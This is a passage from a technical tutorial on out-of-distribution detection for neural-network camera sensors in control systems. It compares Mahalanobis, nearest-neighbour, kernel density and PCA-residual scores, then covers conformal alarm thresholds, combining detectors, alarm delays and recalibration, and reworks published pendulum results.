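The variance is 1.9 along the first principal component, which lies on the diagonal, and 0.1 along the second, which is perpendicular to it. Each vector has a squared length of 2, so D² is 2/1.9 = 1.05 for the vector along the diagonal and 2/0.1 = 20 for the one across it. In general, D² is the sum, over all the principal components, of the squared deviation along each component divided by the variance along it.

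On the pendulum's circle, both features have unit variance and no correlation, so D² is 2 for every normal frame and 0 for the centre. The covered lens falls at the centre, so it counts as the most normal image possible under the Gaussian model. A Gaussian mixture model, which combines several Gaussians, could follow the circle more closely.

A developer can also divide the training frames into groups, each with its own mean, and use the smallest distance to any group's mean as the novelty score. For a classifier the groups are the classes. For the pendulum they could be twelve sectors of 30 degrees each. The developer then has to decide whether each group should have its own covariance matrix or whether they should all share a pooled one:

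Σ = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (vᵢ − μ_c)(vᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ.

Separate matrices fit the circle better than a pooled one. The frames in one sector form a short, thin arc, and D² from the sector's mean to the circle's centre is over 9,000. The arcs point in different directions, so the pooled matrix describes a round cloud, and D² to the centre falls to about 86. Normal frames score at most about 6 with the pooled matrix, so it can still distinguish them from the centre.

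Separate matrices also need far more data. For d features and n training vectors, the average D² over the training vectors is exactly d if the covariance is calculated by dividing by n. For new vectors from the same normal distribution, the average is about d·n/(n − d − 2), because an estimated covariance matrix underestimates the variance in some directions. With 256 features and 5,400 training frames, that is 269 instead of 256. With 450 frames in each sector, it is 600, more than twice the training average. A developer can detect this problem by comparing the scores of the training frames with those of normal frames held out of the fit.

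Shrinkage reduces it by mixing the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_a = (1 − a)Σ + a·t·I,

where I is the identity matrix, t is the average variance of the features and a is between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances, which have the largest effect on D². In the example with a correlation of 0.9, setting a = 0.1 raises the variance across the diagonal from 0.1 to 0.19, so D² for (1, −1) falls from 20 to 10.5. That makes the score less sensitive to a real departure from the normal correlation, so a should be no larger than the shortage of data requires. One way to choose it is to maximise the Gaussian likelihood of held-out normal frames.

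### When vectors differ in length

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, attribute the usual Mahalanobis detector for classifiers to Lee and colleagues (2018). The detector uses one mean per class and a pooled covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues applied it to several layers, but most later work uses only the vector just before the class scores. Abdelzad and colleagues had objected that the features are not guaranteed to be normally distributed, and Müller and Hein tested how much this matters.

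Müller and Hein compared two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. A SwinV2 network classified more accurately than a standard vision transformer (87.1% against 84.5%), but its Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of novel classes, compared with 31.3% for the standard transformer. The lengths of the feature vectors help explain the gap. If 1,024 independent features each followed a normal distribution with zero mean and unit variance, nearly all vectors would have lengths between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein simulated vectors from the Gaussian model fitted to SwinV2's features and found that their lengths varied little within each class. The real lengths varied much more, both within and between classes.

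The classes also differed in shape. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's covariance departed from the pooled covariance, and the average departure was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for the other transformer. For SwinV2, short vectors consistently got low novelty scores, even when they came from novel images. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the vectors of novel images and got worse when they shortened them.

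Mahalanobis++ divides each vector by its length, v/‖v‖, to remove differences in length before estimating the means and the covariance. Suppose normal vectors have a mean of (10, 10), with a standard deviation of 7 along the diagonal and 1 across it, and a blank frame produces (1, 0). This vector is 13.4 from the mean along the diagonal and 0.7 across it, so D² = 180.5/49 + 0.5/1 = 4.2. About 95% of normal vectors in two dimensions have a D² below 6, so a detector with that threshold would accept the blank frame if the vectors were not normalised. After normalisation, the frame is clearly novel, because (1, 0) points 45 degrees away from the normal direction and normal vectors are typically only about 4 degrees away.

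Müller and Hein also tested 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as noise, and counted a test as failed if a detector's FPR95 was 10% or more. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests on three networks, while the normalised version failed none. This is encouraging for a plant camera, because Müller and Hein found that black or single-colour frames often produce short feature vectors.

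However, normalisation hides any haze that weakens every feature equally. On the pendulum's circle, the vectors of normal frames all have the same length, so normalising a covered-lens vector such as (0.01, 0) moves it onto the circle, where it looks like an ordinary frame. The vision transformer with the low FPR95 already had vectors of similar length, and normalisation slightly worsened its results. A developer should therefore check the lengths of the training vectors and normalise only if they vary widely.

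### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Müller and Hein also describe a variant that Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021 for novel classes that resemble the known ones. It fits one extra Gaussian to all the training vectors, ignoring the classes, and subtracts its distance:

novelty score = min_c D²_c(v) − D²_all(v).

Suppose two classes have means of (5, 0) and (−5, 0), with unit variances within each class. Across both classes, the variance is 26 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The vector (0, 0), midway between the classes, has a class distance of 25 and an overall distance of 0, so its score is 25. The vector (5, 4) has a class distance of 16 and an overall distance of 25/26 + 16, so its score is −0.96, the same as for the class mean (5, 0). The deviation in the second feature adds 16 to both distances and cancels out, because that feature doesn't separate the classes.

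This cancellation can help distinguish a new breed of dog from the known breeds, since a strange background no longer affects the score. But it could also hide a camera fault. Even (5, 100) would score −0.96, although its second feature is 100 standard deviations from normal. The relative distance is also useless with a single group, because the two Gaussians are then identical and every score is zero. To use it with a network that measures an angle, the developer would have to divide the training frames into groups, and even then it would be a strange choice for detecting fog.

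### Nearest neighbours and kernel density

A nearest-neighbour detector scores a vector by its distance to the k-th nearest training vector. It assumes only that every normal image has similar images in the training set, so normal data need not form a cloud. If the pendulum's training frames are one degree apart, a new normal frame is at most 0.012 from its nearest neighbour on the circle. The centre is 1.41 from every training frame, so the detector easily catches the covered lens.

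With k = 1, a single foggy frame in the training set can make other foggy frames look normal. A larger k reduces this risk, but k must not exceed the number of examples of the rarest kind of normal image. Uneven training data also cause false alarms. If frames near the upright position are ten degrees apart instead of one, a normal frame there can be ten times as far from its nearest neighbour as frames elsewhere. The method of Sun and colleagues (2022), which Müller and Hein include in their comparison, searches among normalised vectors. For vectors a and b of length 1, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2·cos(angle), so the method effectively compares angles, and the caution about hazy frames also applies.

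Kernel density estimation places a small Gaussian bump on every training vector and averages them:

p(v) = 1/(n(2πh²)^(d/2)) · Σᵢ exp(−‖v − vᵢ‖²/(2h²)).

The novelty score is −log p(v), and the bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. The method assumes that the density is smooth at the scale of h. Kernel density estimation is closely related to the one-class SVM. When ν = 1, the SVM's weights sum to 1 and none can exceed 1/n, so each equals 1/n. The SVM's kernel sum is then proportional to the density estimate, with γ = 1/(2h²). A bandwidth of 1 therefore leads to the same mistake on the pendulum's circle as γ = ½, and a bandwidth of 0.5 avoids it.

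Both methods deteriorate as the number of features grows. For d independent standardised features, the squared distance between two normal vectors averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). With 4 features that is 8 ± 5.7, and with 256 features it is 512 ± 45. A fault that moves one feature by 5 standard deviations adds an average of 25 to the squared distance, which is more than four times the normal spread with 4 features but only about half of it with 256. Real features are correlated, so they behave like fewer independent ones, but the trend is the same. If a normal image's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than a randomly chosen training image, that is a warning sign of this problem.

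Kernel density estimation can also run into numerical problems. With h = 1 and 4,096 features, a typical term in the sum is e⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶, which a computer rounds to zero, so every image may get an infinite novelty score. Working with logarithms prevents this, but the nearest training vector usually dominates the sum, which in practice makes the density estimate a nearest-neighbour score. If the nearest vector's squared distance is 20 smaller than the next one's, the nearest vector contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much.

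### The residual from the principal components

PCA can provide a novelty score as well as a shorter vector. If the columns of V are the principal components that the developer keeps, the score is the squared length of the remainder:

r(v) = ‖(v − μ) − VVᵀ(v − μ)‖².

This assumes that normal vectors lie close to a flat subspace. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, keeping only the diagonal direction gives (1, 1) a residual of 0 and (1, −1) a residual of 2. However, (10, 10) also has a residual of 0, although its squared Mahalanobis distance is 105. Bouman and Heskes found the same failure in linear autoencoders, whose reconstruction error equals this residual up to a constant factor.

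On the pendulum's circle the variance is the same in every direction, so there is no good direction to discard. Pulsipher and colleagues also found that, for several disturbances, the first three principal components of their last-block features separated normal from novel frames almost perfectly. A detector that used only the residual from those three components would discard that information.

The residual has an advantage over the Mahalanobis distance when training images are scarce, because it doesn't divide by small, badly estimated variances. It can still overfit. If there are fewer training images than features and the developer keeps every component with any variance, every training image has a residual of zero, but new normal images do not. If the developer keeps too few components, the normal residual contains so much ordinary variation that a small fault goes undetected.

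### What each score costs

The table gives rough estimates of the computing resources needed for 256 features and 50,000 training images. The one-class SVM estimate uses ν = 0.001 and the smallest possible number of support vectors, and the PCA estimate uses 32 components.

| Score | Work to fit | Numbers stored | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | Quadratic programme with up to 1.25 billion distinct kernel values | At least 12,800 | At least 12,800 |
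| Mahalanobis, one mean | Covariance matrix and its inverse | 33,000 | 66,000 |
| Nearest neighbour | None | 12.8 million | 12.8 million |
| Kernel density | Choice of bandwidth | 12.8 million | 12.8 million, plus 50,000 exponentials |
| PCA residual | Covariance matrix and its main components | 8,400 | 8,500 |

SVM solvers don't have to store all the kernel values at once, and Abdelzad and colleagues report that training their detector took a few minutes. A badly chosen γ can make every training image a support vector, and the one-class SVM then needs as much computation per image as kernel density estimation.

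For a pendulum camera, an ordinary processor can run even the nearest-neighbour search, which needs about 400 million multiplications a second at 30 frames a second. With a million training images and 1,024 features, the detector would store about a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes, and a full search would need a billion multiplications for each image. The memory and computation required at that size are a good reason to prefer a Gaussian model.

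### Scores compared on the same features

Müller and Hein applied many of these scores to the features of the same 44 ImageNet networks, using five sets of novel images. The table gives the average FPR95 over those sets, where lower is better. The middle column averages over the 15 convolutional networks among the 44 (the ResNet, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt designs). ViM combines a PCA residual with the classifier's class scores.

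| Score | All 44 networks | 15 convolutional networks | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 49.3% | 67.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 45.8% | 49.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 36.4% | 52.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 45.4% | 62.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | 43.7% | 70.4% |

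Normalised Mahalanobis distance is the best choice on average, and it improved on the ordinary version for all but three networks. One of those three is ResNet-50, the closest of these examples to a plain convolutional sensor network. Normalising the relative Mahalanobis distance made it worse on all three standard ResNets. But for a ResNet-50 that had learned by comparing pairs of images, normalising the ordinary distance reduced FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%. Developers should therefore test both versions on their own network.

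The nearest-neighbour score also uses normalised vectors, so normalisation can't explain why Mahalanobis++ beats it by 14 points. The Gaussian model probably does better because it accounts for correlations between features and uses the class labels to calculate a mean for each class, whereas the nearest-neighbour search ignores the labels. A network that measures an angle has no class labels, so it might not get the same benefit.

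The ranking also depends on how similar the novel images are to the training classes. With SwinV2, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 1.6% on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, compared with 13.9% for the energy score, which is computed from the network's output. The energy score did better on SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet, with 47.8% compared with 62.0% for Mahalanobis++. Some of these apparent errors may be correct decisions, because most of the five sets contain a few objects from ImageNet's classes. NINCO contains no such objects, and on that set normalisation reduced the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis detector by 10.9 points, compared with 7.6 points over all five sets.

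The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. On CIFAR-100, the nearest-neighbour, ViM and two Mahalanobis scores all had an FPR95 between 73% and 80% with a ResNet-18. Mahalanobis++ reached 18.6% with a small vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image dataset.

The comparison leaves out the one-class SVM, and its main tests all use features from the end of a classifier to detect novel objects, scenes or textures. It therefore doesn't show whether Pulsipher and colleagues would have detected their blurred frames if they had replaced the SVM on the pendulum network's last block with another score. A nearest-neighbour score on standardised but unnormalised vectors would be a sensible alternative. It can follow normal frames that lie along a curve, it needs no class labels, and searching 5,400 training frames takes little compute. A Mahalanobis distance with a mean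 for each sector of angles would be a good second detector, since it is more sensitive when features that normally rise and fall together stop doing so.

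## Setting the alarm threshold and combining detectors

A fitted boundary doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate, because a normal new frame can fall just outside it. With ν at 0.0001, the pendulum network's two detectors still rejected 1.43% and 2.73% of new clean frames. These rates are rough estimates, because they correspond to about 11 and 21 false alarms on some 775 test frames. The first detector's true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.5%.

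Pulsipher and colleagues suggest raising the threshold by a small tolerance. From a plot of the scores, they judge that raising it from 0 to 0.1 would put nearly all the normal frames below it. This would reduce false alarms, but the operator still wouldn't know what false-alarm rate to expect.

Another shortcut is to assume that scores on normal data follow a Gaussian distribution and set the threshold three standard deviations above their mean. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, warn against assuming this about a network's activations and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance. It guarantees that at most 1/k² of values lie more than k standard deviations from the mean. For a threshold at three standard deviations, it guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is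 at most 11%. Guaranteeing at most 1% requires ten standard deviations, and many faults would stay below a threshold that high. It is better to measure how high the scores go on normal data.

### The held-out quantile

To do this, the developer sets aside normal images that played no part in training the sensor network or fitting the detector. These are the calibration images. With n of them and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of their novelty scores, where

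k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 calibration images and a target of 1%, k is 990, so the detector raises an alarm for any score above the 990th smallest calibration score.

This works because a new normal image, if it is no different in kind from the 999 calibration images, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when its score is sorted with theirs. Its score exceeds the 990th smallest calibration score only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. This holds for any score distribution and any detector. A useless detector would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only about 1% of the faults.

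Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same rule as a p-value. For a new novelty score s,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s)/(n + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm if p ≤ α. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% target requires at least 99 calibration images and a 0.01% target requires at least 9,999.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. For any one set of 999 images, the actual rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. It is above 1% for about 46% of such sets and above 1.5% for about 7%. Bates and colleagues point out that this is unsatisfying for someone who has only one calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a stricter threshold that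 keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. For 90% confidence with 999 images, the threshold moves from the 990th to the 994th smallest score. The average false-alarm rate then falls to 0.6%, but the detector misses somewhat more faults.

Faulty frames in the calibration set usually make the detector less sensitive, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). Suppose 20 of the 999 frames are foggy and have the 20 highest scores. The threshold, which is the 990th smallest score, then belongs to a foggy frame, and 11 of the 20 would not set off the alarm. A person should therefore look at the highest-scoring calibration frames before setting the threshold.

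### Why video breaks the guarantee

The argument about ranks requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Photographs taken at random times under the same conditions satisfy this, but consecutive video frames don't, because each one closely resembles the one before.

At ten frames a second, 999 consecutive frames cover only 100 seconds. They might all show the rod in the same afternoon light, and a threshold based on them could fail the next morning. A better calibration set uses frames from many days, taken from whole recordings held out from training. Pulsipher and colleagues divided their cart-pole images at random, so frames from one simulation could be in both the training and the test data. A calibration set made this way would contain near-copies of training frames, and their scores would be too low.

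Slow drift breaks exchangeability even if the original sample was good. Suppose normal scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives 1% false alarms. If dust on the lens raises the average score by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 3.4%. A rise of one standard deviation brings it to 9.2%.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, handle changing conditions with adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced. It adjusts the target after every observation:

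αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here γ sets the size of the adjustment, and eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. If this rule were applied to false alarms, each false alarm would lower αₜ and so raise the threshold, which would fall slowly during quiet periods. Over T observations, the error rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ), however the data change. With α₁ = α = 1%, γ = 0.01 and an hour of frames, this bound is 0.28 percentage points.

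However, the method needs feedback on its errors. Lin and colleagues use it to predict whether a vehicle is about to collide, and the vehicle's later movements show whether the prediction was right. A novelty detector gets no such feedback. If its software counted every alarm as false, a lasting fog would push the threshold up until only about 1% of foggy frames set off an alarm. For a plant camera, it is safer to recalibrate the threshold regularly with frames that a person has checked.

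### Two detectors and one operator

Since the first-block detector catches blur that the last-block detector misses, Pulsipher and colleagues propose running both and raising an alarm if either one does. The false-alarm rate of this union is

1.43% + 2.73% − (share of normal frames that both flag).

The overlap between the two detectors' false alarms can be anything from 0 to 1.43%, so the union's false-alarm rate is between 2.73% and 4.16%. If the false alarms were independent, the rate would be 4.12%. At ten frames a second, the operator would get a false alarm every 2.4 to 3.7 seconds on average.

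Pulsipher and colleagues think false alarms are rare enough for their detectors to combine well in this way. That may be true for a set of separate test images, but not for a control room. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, describes the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, which injured 26 people. Alarms came every two to three seconds, and two operators, who had to deal with 275 of them in the last ten minutes before the explosion, failed to recognise that an outlet valve was stuck.

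Calibrating each detector separately doesn't control how often at least one of them raises a false alarm. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) uses three detectors, each with a conformal threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, and accepts an input only if all three accept it. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover the three jointly, and their combined rate could be as high as 15%. Dividing the target rate among the detectors fixes this. For a combined rate of at most 1% with two detectors and 999 calibration images, each detector gets 0.5%, so it alarms when an input scores above its 995th smallest calibration score.

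At ten frames per second, even a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one a day would require a rate of about one in 864,000 frames, and the conformal rule would need at least 863,999 calibration images to set that threshold. The developer therefore has to use more than one frame for each decision.

### Waiting for several frames

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a paper on alarms for business processes, delays an alarm until the score has stayed above the threshold for a set number of consecutive observations. Suppose the pendulum's operator gets an alarm only after three suspicious frames in a row. If frames were independent, a false-alarm rate p per frame would produce one such run every

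(1 − p³)/((1 − p)p³)

frames on average. For the union's rates of 4.16% and 2.73%, that is one false alarm every 24 or 84 minutes instead of every few seconds. The cost is a delay of two more frames, or 0.2 seconds.

Real frames are not independent. A reflection that sets off the detector will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. If a false alarm is followed by another in the next frame 80% of the time, runs of at least three false alarms begin every 19 to 29 seconds. The rule still helps, but much less than it would if frames were independent.

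Hospital monitors have the same problem. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that delaying alarms by 14 seconds in an intensive care unit halved false alarms, and that a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. If successive readings were independent, delays that long would have removed almost all the false alarms.

Requiring an unbroken run can also miss a fault that triggers the detector only intermittently. Adnan analyses a more flexible rule that requires n₁ of the last n readings to exceed the threshold. Suppose a fault triggers the detector on 60% of frames, independently. Within five frames, the chance of three triggers in a row is 39%, and the chance of at least three in any order is 68%. At a false-alarm rate of 4.16% per frame, the flexible rule also triggers about three times as often on normal frames (0.07% of five-frame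 windows instead of 0.02%).

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) combines the p-values of recent frames instead of counting alarms. In a simplified version of its score, each frame with p-value p multiplies a running product by 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. Ten frames at 0.01 give a product of almost 10 million, while ten at 0.5 give 0.03. The full score averages a family of such products.

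Cai and Koutsoukos ran tests on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle, with a Deep SVDD model as the detector and increasing rain as the novelty. With a window of ten frames, one threshold gave a false alarm in 1 of 108 normal drives and an average delay of 14.4 frames. A higher threshold gave no false alarms and an average delay of 17.8 frames. Neither threshold missed any of the 92 drives with heavy rain. These results are promising, but Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings with a short delay, apparently on the same drives. No false alarms in 108 drives is also compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per drive.

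Other ways of combining frames need the same caution. *CODiT* (2022) scores short sequences and combines several p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms and assumes the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues prove that p-values from one calibration set are slightly correlated. With three times as many test images as calibration images, this correlation raises a nominal 5% error rate to 20.5%. For ten frames and 999 calibration images, their formula gives only 5.1%, so the similarity between frames is a much bigger concern than the shared calibration set.

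Because theory provides so little guidance for correlated frames, the developer should measure the complete alarm rule on long normal recordings. A useful target is the average run length, which is the average number of frames before a false alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) uses it to set thresholds because it is the inverse of the false-alarm rate. One false alarm per eight-hour shift corresponds to 288,000 frames at ten frames a second. If false alarms occur independently, 24 hours of normal footage with no false alarms would give about 95% confidence of meeting that target.

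Such a test can also show that no acceptable setting exists. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) tested a monitor that checks 20 connections in 151 overlapping time windows. Even with a strict threshold for each check, 90% of normal runs had a false alarm. Raising the threshold and requiring more consecutive exceedances reduced this to 10%, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes.

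### Combining scores instead of alarms

A developer can combine the detectors' scores, rather than their alarms, and calibrate the result as one detector. The simplest choice is the maximum of the standardised scores, which LA-OOD also uses across layers. Calibrating the maximum accounts for overlap between the detectors' false alarms. If two detectors always raised false alarms together, splitting a 1% target equally between them would give a combined rate of only 0.5% and make them less sensitive than necessary.

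Standardisation doesn't make the extremes of two scores comparable. If one detector's normal scores sometimes reach 8 standard deviations and the other's rarely exceed 3, the first largely determines the threshold, and the second can hardly ever raise an alarm. Converting each score to a p-value and using the smaller p-value avoids this. The developer then needs one set of normal images for the conversion and another for the final threshold.

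Averaging the scores works better for faults that affect both detectors moderately. A learned weighting, for example from logistic regression, can favour whichever detector is more useful, but it needs labelled faults. The table compares these rules on two independent detectors whose scores on normal data follow a standard normal distribution. Each rule has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the weighting was learned from faults that affected only detector A.

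| Rule | Alarm when | A = 3, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 3 | A = 2, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union or maximum | Either score exceeds 2.58 | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Average | Average exceeds 1.64 | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Learned weighting (all on A) | A exceeds 2.33 | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

For the pendulum, the union or maximum is safer because only one of the two detectors, the first-block detector, responds to blur. A weighting learned from blocked frames could easily give that detector too little weight, and the system would then miss blur.

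*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposes a compromise that doesn't need labelled faults. The method sorts the detectors' p-values and compares the i-th smallest with a limit proportional to i. Either one very small p-value or several moderately small ones can therefore raise the alarm. A correction factor in the limits makes the test for a single extreme value stricter.

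### What happens after an alarm

The simplest automatic response is to hold the last trusted reading. This may work for a tank whose level changes over several minutes, but it can't work for long with a balancing pole. If a pole with its mass one metre above the pivot starts at rest with a 1-degree lean and nothing corrects it, it will lean about 1.5 degrees after 0.3 seconds and more than 11 degrees after one second. When the alarm requires three suspicious frames, the software should go back to the reading before the first of them, because the readings from those frames may already be wrong.

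The system can also hand control to a person or to a backup controller that doesn't use the camera. Pulsipher and colleagues suggest prompting the operator to return to manual control, which requires someone to be available and have time to react. Stopping the process is safe for many machines but not for an aircraft about to land.

The more harm an unnecessary response does, the fewer false alarms are tolerable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts a lift door, which can reopen unnecessarily without much harm, with an automatic system that steers an aircraft away from the ground, whose unnecessary interventions disrupt the mission. A plant could use a low threshold to warn the operator and a higher one to take the camera out of the control loop.

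A warning without a shutdown is sometimes enough. Lin and colleagues changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass in a cart-pole simulation. Many of these changes produced movements very unlike those in training, yet the controller still kept the pole and cart within safe limits. But its inputs were exact positions and speeds, so the experiment doesn't show how well a camera-based controller would perform.

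Detection delay limits all of these responses. In the test by Cai and Koutsoukos, the delay was 17.8 frames, or 0.89 seconds at 20 frames a second. A car at 90 km/h travels 22 metres in that time. The longest acceptable delay is the time between the first bad reading and the point where harm becomes unavoidable, minus the time the response takes. Among the settings that meet this limit and catch enough faults, the best is the one with the fewest false alarms. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) compares alarm systems similarly, by delay and false-alarm rate at a fixed rate of missed faults. An alarm before the fault begins counts as false, so a chance early alarm isn't treated as a fast detection.

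### Recalibrating after retraining

Retraining changes the sensor network's filters, and with them the meaning of every feature. A feature that responded to the rod's left edge may afterwards respond to the wall. Even retraining on the same images from a new random start can do this, so the old threshold no longer means anything. The developer has to repeat the following steps:

1. Freeze the new network and compute its features for the new training images.
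2. Refit everything that depends on those features, including the weights that reduce each map to one number, the standardisation and the one-class model. The best layer may also have changed.
3. Compute new scores for the calibration images and set new thresholds, including the one for the combined detectors.
4. Replay long normal recordings and known faults to check the time between false alarms, the missed faults and the delay.

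Old calibration images are still usable if they show current conditions and the network has not trained on them. The second condition is easy to violate because engineers often retrain a network on the frames that caused trouble. Cai and Koutsoukos collected 2,040 new images for calibration, in addition to the 8,160 they had used to train their network.

If the new training set includes fog, foggy frames become normal and belong in the calibration set too. The false-alarm rate should then be measured separately for each condition. With equal numbers of clear and foggy frames, an overall rate of 1% could mean 0.1% in clear weather and 1.9% in fog, and the operator would get many false alarms on every foggy day.

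## A complete example: image sensors for a pendulum and a cart-pole

Retraining a sensor network on new kinds of images changes what its detector accepts as normal. Pulsipher and colleagues trained their pendulum network seven times on different sets of images and fitted the same two detectors to every version. They published the sensor errors in one table and the detection rates in two others, but didn't calculate how closely the alarms follow the errors. We can check this by joining the tables, at least for averages.

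### Seven versions of one sensor

The images come from 200 simulated runs in which a motor pushed the pendulum at random. The runs produced 7,750 frames, of which 70% were used for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. Pulsipher and colleagues then used ImgAug, a library for altering images, to make copies with six kinds of disturbance: random blockages, out-of-focus blur, fog, random pixel noise, a change of perspective that imitates a shifted camera, and splatter on the lens.

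Sensor A trained only on clean frames. Sensors B to G each trained on clean frames plus one kind of disturbed frame, in the order just given, from blockages for Sensor B to splatter for Sensor G. For each sensor, the kinds of frame it trained on count as normal and all others as novel. Sensor A therefore has six novel disturbances and each of the others has five, which makes 36 sensor-disturbance pairs in total.

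The network's error e is the straight-line distance between the predicted point (the angle's sine and cosine) and the true one. If both points lie on the unit circle and are an angle δ apart, then

e = 2 sin(δ/2), so δ = 2 arcsin(e/2).

The conversion is approximate because the network's output can lie off the circle, and because converting an average error is not the same as averaging the angles. For comparison with the larger errors, a network that always returned (0, 0) would have an error of 1, and one that returned random points on the circle would average 4/π, or about 1.27.

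The units are also uncertain. *Systems and methods of monitoring and controlling an industrial process* (2022), a patent with Pulsipher among its inventors, lists the same seven errors for Sensor A but labels them mean squared errors. If they are squared distances, the typical error on clean frames is about 9 degrees instead of 1.4. The angles for blur, noise, shifts and splatter would also be larger than those given here, and those for blockages and fog slightly smaller. The order of the disturbances, from mildest to worst, is the same either way.

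Training on a disturbance usually removed most of the error it caused. On foggy frames, the error was 1.141 for Sensor A and 0.066 for Sensor D, which had trained on fog. Errors stayed higher for blockages and camera shifts, at 0.293 and 0.199, even for the sensors trained on them. Some blockages hide the whole rod, so no training could make those readings accurate.

Training on one disturbance had unpredictable effects on the others. Training on blockages reduced the error on noisy frames from 0.598 to 0.148, but training on blur raised the error on foggy frames from 1.141 to 1.493, which is worse than random guessing.

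### Thirty-six ways to build the detector

Pulsipher and colleagues compared 36 configurations of the detector on Sensor A, covering every combination of four choices and using the same type of one-class SVM throughout. They took features from the first or the last block, and read the maps after the convolution, activation or pooling. They reduced each map to one number, using either its maximum or the weighted sum from two-directional PCA. They then standardised the features, scaled them to the range from 0 to 1, or left them unchanged.

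Six of the 36 configurations are duplicates, which leaves 30 distinct ones. Max-pooling always keeps a map's largest value, so the maximum is the same before and after pooling. The published detection rates within each of these pairs are identical.

Blur produced the sharpest differences between configurations. The nine that used the maximum on the first block flagged 94% to 100% of blurred frames, and no other flagged more than 36%. Pulsipher and colleagues attribute this kind of result to the layer, because early blocks respond to small patterns and late blocks to large ones. But the weighted sum on the first block also missed most blurred frames, so the choice of summary matters as much as the layer.

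The edge filter from the start suggests why. Where a row of pixels jumps from 0 to 1, the filter gives a total of 3 at two positions and 0 elsewhere. If blur spreads the jump over several pixels, as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, the totals become 0.75, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.75. The maximum falls from 3 to 1.5, but the sum is 6 in both cases. A weighted sum would also change little if neighbouring cells have similar weights. This is only a plausible explanation, since the trained filters may look quite different.

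Pulsipher and colleagues kept two configurations. Both take the maps after pooling and standardise the features. The first-block detector uses the maximum, and the last-block detector uses the weighted sum. The table shows their results for Sensor A.

| Test frames | Mean error | Approximate angle | First-block detector flags | Last-block detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (normal) | 0.024 | 1.4° | 1.43% | 2.73% |
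| Blur | 0.165 | 9.5° | 100% | 0% |
| Noise | 0.598 | 35° | 100% | 100% |
| Shifted camera | 0.750 | 44° | 74.87% | 96.35% |
| Splatter | 0.890 | 53° | 100% | 100% |
| Blockages | 1.092 | 66° | 74.61% | 100% |
| Fog | 1.141 | 70° | 100% | 100% |

The first detector catches all the blurred frames that the second misses, but it misses a quarter of the blocked frames, which the second catches. Raising an alarm whenever either detector does would catch at least 96% of the frames with each disturbance, but it would also include the false alarms from both.

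These figures are probably optimistic, because Pulsipher and colleagues chose the configurations using the same disturbed frames on which they reported the results. Sensors B to G are a better test because they are new networks, although the disturbances are the same. The first-block detector's average detection rate over the novel disturbances was 92% for Sensor A and 76% for the other six, while the last-block detector's rates were 83% and 74%. The different training sets may explain part of these drops.

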